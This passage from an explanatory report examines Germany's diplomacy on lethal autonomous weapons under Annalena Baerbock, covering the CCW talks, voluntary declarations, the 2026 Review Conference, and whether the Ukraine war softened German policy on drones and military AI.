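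Austria closed the conference with a Chair's Summary, which other states could support. It covered human control, accountability, international law and the ethical objections to these weapons. Three weeks later, Germany praised the conference as "a valuable forum for exchanging views", but by November 2024 it had not officially endorsed the summary, according to Çetin and Menninger. Chile, Colombia and Mexico, which also had feminist foreign policies, had done so. Germany apparently still had not endorsed it by April 2025, when it listed four international texts on military AI that it had endorsed and did not include the Vienna summary.

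Germany may have held back because it disagreed with Austria about the treaty, which Austria wanted states to conclude by 2026. Austria also wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that target people in ways that violate human dignity. It saw no need for the word "lethal", and wanted the rules to draw on human rights law because police forces might use such weapons too. Germany's proposals were narrower on most of these points and tied to the CCW.

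The missing endorsement is more noticeable because the two governments worked together elsewhere. Çetin and Menninger point out that both governments shared responsibility for an item in the UN's disarmament agenda about keeping humans in control of the use of force.

Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each hosted a smaller conference in 2023 or 2024 that helped prepare for the one in Vienna. Germany commended all five in its May 2024 submission. But according to Çetin and Menninger, the Foreign Office had not officially taken part in the meetings in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines or Sierra Leone. They saw this as a broken promise to engage more with partners in the Global South.

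These were regional meetings, so a European government's absence is less surprising than it would have been in Vienna. But Germany missed arguments that rarely came up in Geneva. In Manila, small island states warned that autonomous submarine warfare could damage fishing grounds and marine life. Delegates in Trinidad and Tobago discussed the widening technological gap between rich and poor countries, and those in Sierra Leone worried about armed groups and terrorists acquiring the weapons. Çetin and Menninger found none of these concerns in Germany's submission.

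### REAIM and the other voluntary texts

The REAIM summits cover military AI as a whole, and governments that endorse their conclusions make a political commitment. Germany endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 and the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024. It also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, and helped carry it out by chairing the working group on oversight with Austria.

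In February 2025, three months before Baerbock left office, Germany endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. It is the closest of the four to the coalition's pledge because it deals specifically with weapons. However, it is not legally binding, and a government that broke it would face embarrassment at most.

Germany regarded all this as useful in its own right. In its May 2024 submission, it credited REAIM and the American declaration with helping to develop "norms for responsible behaviour", a phrase similar to Baerbock's in Geneva the year before. There is some evidence that such norms can reach the armed forces. After the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the next German government endorsed its "Pathways to Action" and told parliament that it was taking the contents into account in all relevant regulations. A government can turn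 a non-binding text into orders for its own army, but other countries cannot insist that it does so, and a later government can withdraw the orders.

Voluntary texts can also reduce pressure for a treaty, because governments that oppose binding rules can cite them as proof of responsibility. Germany rejected that use, calling the American declaration and REAIM complementary and continuing to ask for a CCW protocol. The results still differed sharply, because Germany could endorse a declaration in a day, while the protocol needed the consent of Russia and the United States.

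### Should Germany have looked beyond the CCW?

The main argument for staying in Geneva is that the states developing military AI take part in the CCW. France made this argument in 2024, and added that the CCW's structure allows states to add protocols as technology changes. Germany likewise stressed the presence of countries with technologically advanced armed forces, and called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task. A treaty without the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would mainly restrict countries that were not going to build them. The CCW's expert group also combines military, legal, technical and diplomatic knowledge.

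But those same countries can block a treaty, and had done so in 2021. Çetin and Menninger add that the CCW is less inclusive than its defenders suggest. Many poorer states cannot afford to follow the talks. Russia regularly disputes the right of outside organisations to attend, and their representatives have had to leave the room. Citing the researcher Ishmael Bhila, Çetin and Menninger argue that heavily armed states dominate the discussion and that the results omit the concerns of smaller ones. Germany could point to some progress on inclusiveness, as Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined the Convention.

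Mexico preferred the General Assembly, which has nearly universal membership. Its members could vote to open negotiations, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Both sides can cite that precedent, because the vote led to a treaty, but neither Germany nor any nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Landmines are a better precedent for leaving the CCW. In the 1990s, governments unhappy with its weak rules on mines negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside it. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Baerbock still urged the remaining states to join in her 2023 Geneva speech, so she evidently thought a treaty could be worthwhile without the great powers. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to police, because a software update might make a remotely operated drone autonomous without any visible change.

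Germany's choice of forum had a drawback. Its November 2024 paper described the goal in Geneva as a "landing zone that can be acceptable in consensus", and its narrow definition of LAWS makes sense given that goal. Military powers should find it easiest to accept a ban on weapons that no army wants. If they refuse even that, Germany has given up a broader ban and received nothing in return.

Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues were already discussing alternatives to the CCW in 2022. In April 2024, members of the Wagenknecht group asked the German government whether it would prefer another forum if the Geneva talks had produced nothing binding by the end of that year. Germany's November paper left little room for another forum, and the following April Germany promised to continue its work in the expert group. Setting a date after which it would negotiate elsewhere might have given Germany more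 leverage. Russia might have used the deadline as an excuse to walk out, though it had boycotted the talks before without such an excuse.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group mainly produced a "rolling text", a draft of possible elements for an instrument, which the group's chair revised as the talks went on. Germany had welcomed this method and hoped to finish the work by the end of 2025. Instead, the question went to the CCW's next Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, a year and a half after Baerbock left the ministry.

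Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Neither Germany nor any of its six partners from the 2022 working paper was among them. The German government still wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it shared part of the proposal's aim.

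Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported broad support for a treaty, but this was not enough under the consensus rule. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text.

Early on Saturday, 21 November, the Convention's 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, explained that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The agreement goes further than the expert group's earlier task of formulating elements, because states are now supposed to work on the instrument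 itself. But they did not agree that it would be binding, and any of them can still block it in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement that year. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Thoni expected the next two years of talks to determine which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Germany and its partners had proposed dividing the rules this way in 2022.

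## Did the war in Ukraine soften Germany's position?

Germany's stated aims on autonomous weapons changed little after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and on one point they became more ambitious. The government did change its attitude to military AI in general and the weapons it was willing to pay for. Critics who think the war softened German policy therefore have a better case on armaments than on diplomacy.

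### The claim and the people who make it

The clearest version of this argument comes from the peace movement. In November 2024, Çetin and Menninger wrote that, given the geopolitical tensions, they expected NATO states such as Germany to avoid far-reaching arms control for fear of strategic disadvantage and to use their technological lead to be first with new weapons. They also called Germany's approach defensive and thought it put too little pressure on other governments.

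This is a prediction about NATO states in general rather than a finding about Germany. To support it, Çetin and Menninger note that Germany's submission to the UN did not mention feminist foreign policy, but this omission is weak evidence of a military motive. They also concede that Germany had publicly backed binding rules.

In the Bundestag, Al-Dailami and colleagues called the government's attitude ambivalent in August 2022, citing the coalition's narrower wording and Germany's failure to join the statement by 23 states that March. But they blamed the influence of business interests in Western countries, not the war. Two years later, Al-Dailami, Nastić and colleagues argued that the government's restrictive definitions were making autonomous warfare possible.

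It is plausible that the war softened Germany's position, because it changed German views on military force more broadly. Grübel, a member of the Bundestag, and Müller wrote that many Germans had reservations about Bundeswehr operations until the invasion, when sceptics began to accept that Germany might have to defend its security with weapons. IMI, an antimilitarist group, points out that Baerbock began her term asking for stricter controls on arms exports, and that the coalition later abandoned its planned export law. In 2024 the government approved a record 12.83 billion euros of arms exports. But IMI's review of her record does not discuss autonomous weapons.

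Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues wrote that Russia had boycotted the March 2022 talks because of its war, and that this threatened to turn the coalition's pledge into a "Mammutaufgabe", a mammoth task. On this view, Germany's aims had not changed, but the war made them harder to achieve. In *Code and Conflict*, a paper for the SPD-aligned Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Minor (2025) also blamed a minority of states for the deadlock, naming Russia and the United States. By contrast, several NATO members had responded well to the draft text in Geneva.

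Both views could be right, since a government can keep an aim but put less effort into it once success looks unlikely. Dates can show whether the aims changed, though not how much effort went into them.

### Before and after February 2022

| | Before the invasion | After the invasion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons to ban | Those wholly removed from human control | The same group, with more conditions attached | Similar, possibly narrower |
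| Binding or not | Non-binding declaration as a first step (2018) | Legally binding CCW protocol (2024) | More ambitious |
| Forum | CCW | CCW, with some pressure from the General Assembly | Almost none |
| Urgency | Dissatisfied with slow progress | "No further delay", but no fallback | Stronger language |

The war cannot explain the narrower coalition wording, because the three parties presented their agreement in November 2021, three months before the invasion. Nearly four months into the war, the government promised to keep working actively towards an international *Ächtung*, again only for weapons wholly outside human control. Al-Dailami and colleagues quoted that promise to show how little it covered, but it is also evidence that the government still had this aim after the invasion.

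In 2018, when the Greens asked about guidelines for Germany's own weapons purchases, the federal government rejected weapons that take the decision to use force against people away from humans. That sentence was broader than Germany's May 2024 definition, which included extra conditions. However, the 2018 reply as a whole covered only systems entirely removed from human decision. The longer list of conditions in 2024 could be a retreat or just a fuller statement of the same idea.

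On 11 March 2022, fifteen days after the invasion, Germany did not join 23 states in calling for a ban. This is the strongest hint that the war softened Germany's position, but the call was broader than its pre-war position, so Germany might well have declined in peacetime too.

Germany's policy on whether the ban should be binding moved from a voluntary declaration to a binding protocol, the opposite of what the critics describe. Heiko Maas had already asked for binding standards in 2020, so the shift began before the war, and the war did not stop it. Çetin and Menninger list ten states officially opposed to a binding instrument, including Germany's NATO allies Poland and Estonia, which both border Russia.

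Germany chose to work through the CCW in Geneva long before the war. In 2018 the government took much of the credit for the CCW's first informal working group on autonomous weapons, which Germany chaired in 2015 and 2016. The war weakened the case for Geneva because Russia now had even less reason to cooperate, but Germany stayed. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2024 about a fallback forum, the government replied that it did not comment on hypothetical questions. Critics can fairly object that Germany failed to adapt, but that does not mean it softened its aims.

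Germany's language became more urgent during the war. In November 2024 it asked all CCW members to use the remaining time and promised to work towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems". But in May 2024, when asked whether it supported UN Secretary-General Guterres's push for a ban by 2026, the government welcomed all contributions to the debate and did not endorse the date.

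### The submission of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, less than four weeks before Baerbock left office, Germany sent the UN its views on military AI. It was "convinced that technological progress must not be hampered", citing the need to maintain defence and deterrence and the dual-use character of AI, which serves both civilian and military purposes. The Bundeswehr was also examining how AI could give it superiority in information, decision-making and effectiveness.

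Germany's May 2024 submission and its 2025 paper answer different questions, so the contrast between them does not by itself show a change of heart. The UN asked about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2024 and about the opportunities and challenges of military AI as a whole in 2025. A government asked about opportunities will naturally write more about them. Germany did not repeat its call for a ban on LAWS in 2025, but it promised to continue its work in the Geneva expert group, where that question belonged.

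The passages on weapons allow a fairer comparison. Germany still called an effective framework of human control a "necessary condition" for any weapon to comply with international humanitarian law, and added that control involves judgement as well as technology. It described the framework as measures that "set clear boundaries within which the system's algorithm is allowed to operate". This newer wording may be looser than the 2024 demand for continuous control, because a commander could set such boundaries before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, but one sentence in a general paper is weak evidence of a new policy.

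The concern for technology was not new either. In 2019, CCW states had already adopted guiding principles that warned against hampering progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology. In 2018, the German government had told the Greens that the Franco-German position against LAWS did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions. In 2025, Germany applied the same concern to its armed forces and tied it to deterrence. It did not mention Russia or Ukraine, so the war's influence here is an inference, though a reasonable one.

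### Drones for Ukraine

The war had a more visible effect on what Germany funded. It also gave armies a practical reason to want autonomy, because a drone that finds its own way to a target can keep going when the enemy jams its radio link.

In April 2024 members of the Wagenknecht group asked whether Germany was supplying Ukraine with weapons that could detect or attack targets autonomously. The Foreign Office, answering for the government, referred them to the public list of military aid and said it had no information that anyone had used autonomous weapons in an armed conflict.

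In January 2025, the Defence Ministry answered questions about the 4,000 Helsing drones on behalf of the government. It said the contract was between Helsing and Ukraine. Germany paid through a programme for strengthening partner countries' security forces, with money from the general part of the federal budget. The reply does not name the ministry that approved the spending, so it does not show how far the decision was Baerbock's. The government also withheld the price, saying that members of parliament could use it to work out the cost of a single drone.

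The government did not consider the drones LAWS. But it wrote that Germany had no control over how Ukraine used them, and that Ukraine was responsible for using them lawfully. Much of Germany's framework of human control concerns how an army uses a weapon, which for these drones was up to Ukraine. The government must therefore have based its judgment on the drones' design or on Ukraine's own practice.

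Public evidence on what drones in Ukraine do by themselves is contradictory. Çetin and Menninger cite an October 2023 press report that Ukraine was using Saker Scout drones that could find, identify and attack targets even where communications were blocked. Minor concluded in May 2025 that drones advertised as autonomous had so far remained under direct human control when selecting targets and applying force. A drone may have an autonomous mode that its operators rarely use.

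### Loitering munitions for the Bundeswehr

Germany was slower to buy such weapons for itself. The Left Party asked about plans for loitering munitions in August 2022. In January 2025 the Defence Ministry was still examining whether to buy AI-supported drones or comparable weapons.

By early 2026, under the next government, AfD members were referring to a recently announced purchase of loitering munitions, which they found remarkable because earlier coalitions had struggled for almost two decades to give the Bundeswehr armed drones. The Defence Ministry, again replying for the federal government, did not confirm their account in April 2026, but it described credible deterrence, including through AI-supported loitering munitions, as essential to security.

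These weapons would normally fall outside Germany's definition of LAWS. Sauer takes a different view of a comparable weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks air defence radars. Sauer writes that, once activated, it completes the targeting cycle "außerhalb menschlicher Verfügungsgewalt" (outside human control), which is nearly the wording of the coalition agreement. Sauer therefore counts the Harpy among a few fully autonomous weapons that already exist. The government knows of none and evidently gives more weight to the human decisions made before launch.

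### The AI backbone for FCAS

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a joint project of Germany, France and Spain to connect combat aircraft with drones and other systems. It began before the war, so its existence doesn't show that Germany's position softened. But German work on its AI went ahead while Baerbock was minister.

The Bundeswehr's procurement office, which belongs to the Defence Ministry, commissioned a software platform called the "KI-Backbone" (AI backbone). The companies involved included Helsing and IBM's German subsidiary. According to the May 2024 parliamentary reply, the contract cost 47.5 million euros, with 10.8 million for 2023, 24.7 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025. The national contract was meant to build up German companies' expertise, and Germany was not sharing the results with France or Spain at the time.

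A software platform is not a weapon, so Germany's definition of LAWS does not apply to it directly, but it would matter for the drones and aircraft that use the platform. Al-Dailami and colleagues argued in 2022 that FCAS was hard to classify because some of its parts could act autonomously while others remained under human control. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung worried, more practically, that without a clear national position Germany would find it harder to develop, test and certify such systems with its partners.

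### After Baerbock

Johann Wadephul, a Christian Democrat, succeeded Baerbock in May 2025. According to IMI, he said that security, interests and the economy guided his foreign policy, and the new coalition agreement dropped feminist foreign policy. If Baerbock or her party had been the main force behind the proposed ban, one might have expected the new government to abandon it.

The war did not soften Germany's position. In April 2026 the government still wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate those with autonomous functions. When asked about non-binding best practices, it referred to the May 2024 reply, in which Baerbock's government had supported a binding CCW protocol. This confirmed support for a binding protocol only indirectly, but gave no sign that the government had withdrawn it.

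By 2026 the government's tone had changed more than its aims. In 2018, when the Greens asked about the danger of an arms race, the government acknowledged that autonomous functions could reinforce existing trends towards rearmament. In 2026, when the AfD asked whether buying AI-supported loitering munitions might set off an arms race, the government cited the need for deterrence and called AI-supported weapons necessary for the armed forces. Some of this difference may be because the Foreign Office sent the 2018 reply and the Defence Ministry sent the one in 2026.

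The AfD members also asked how Germany could seek bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for autonomous systems. The government replied that the responsible units worked closely together. The government's narrow definition resolves more of the conflict, because the proposed ban does not cover the weapons Germany wants to build or buy.

Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that Germany's position may since have loosened. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert, 2026), an investigation for the newsroom Correctiv, reported that the government considered it possible in principle to use weapons without human involvement and was pressing other countries for more leeway. The view that such use is possible is not entirely new, since Germany had defended it for Patriot in 2024. Pressing for more leeway would be a real softening, but it would have come well after Baerbock left office.

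Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, likewise accused Germany of keeping its options open. But in Fersen's account of the expert group's last session that September, the United States and Russia pushed for weaker wording into the night. This fits the view that other governments did most to hold back the talks.

At home, the debate was turning to the Bundeswehr's own weapons. The Left Party still wanted a binding ban as well as regulation, according to the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, noted that the Bundeswehr planned to use weapons with autonomous capabilities, and urged Germany to work hard for international rules. The government maintained that armed uncrewed systems faced the same legal requirements as other weapons,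 as the Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026) reported. In December Ralf Stegner, of the governing Social Democrats, nonetheless called for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons, according to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026).
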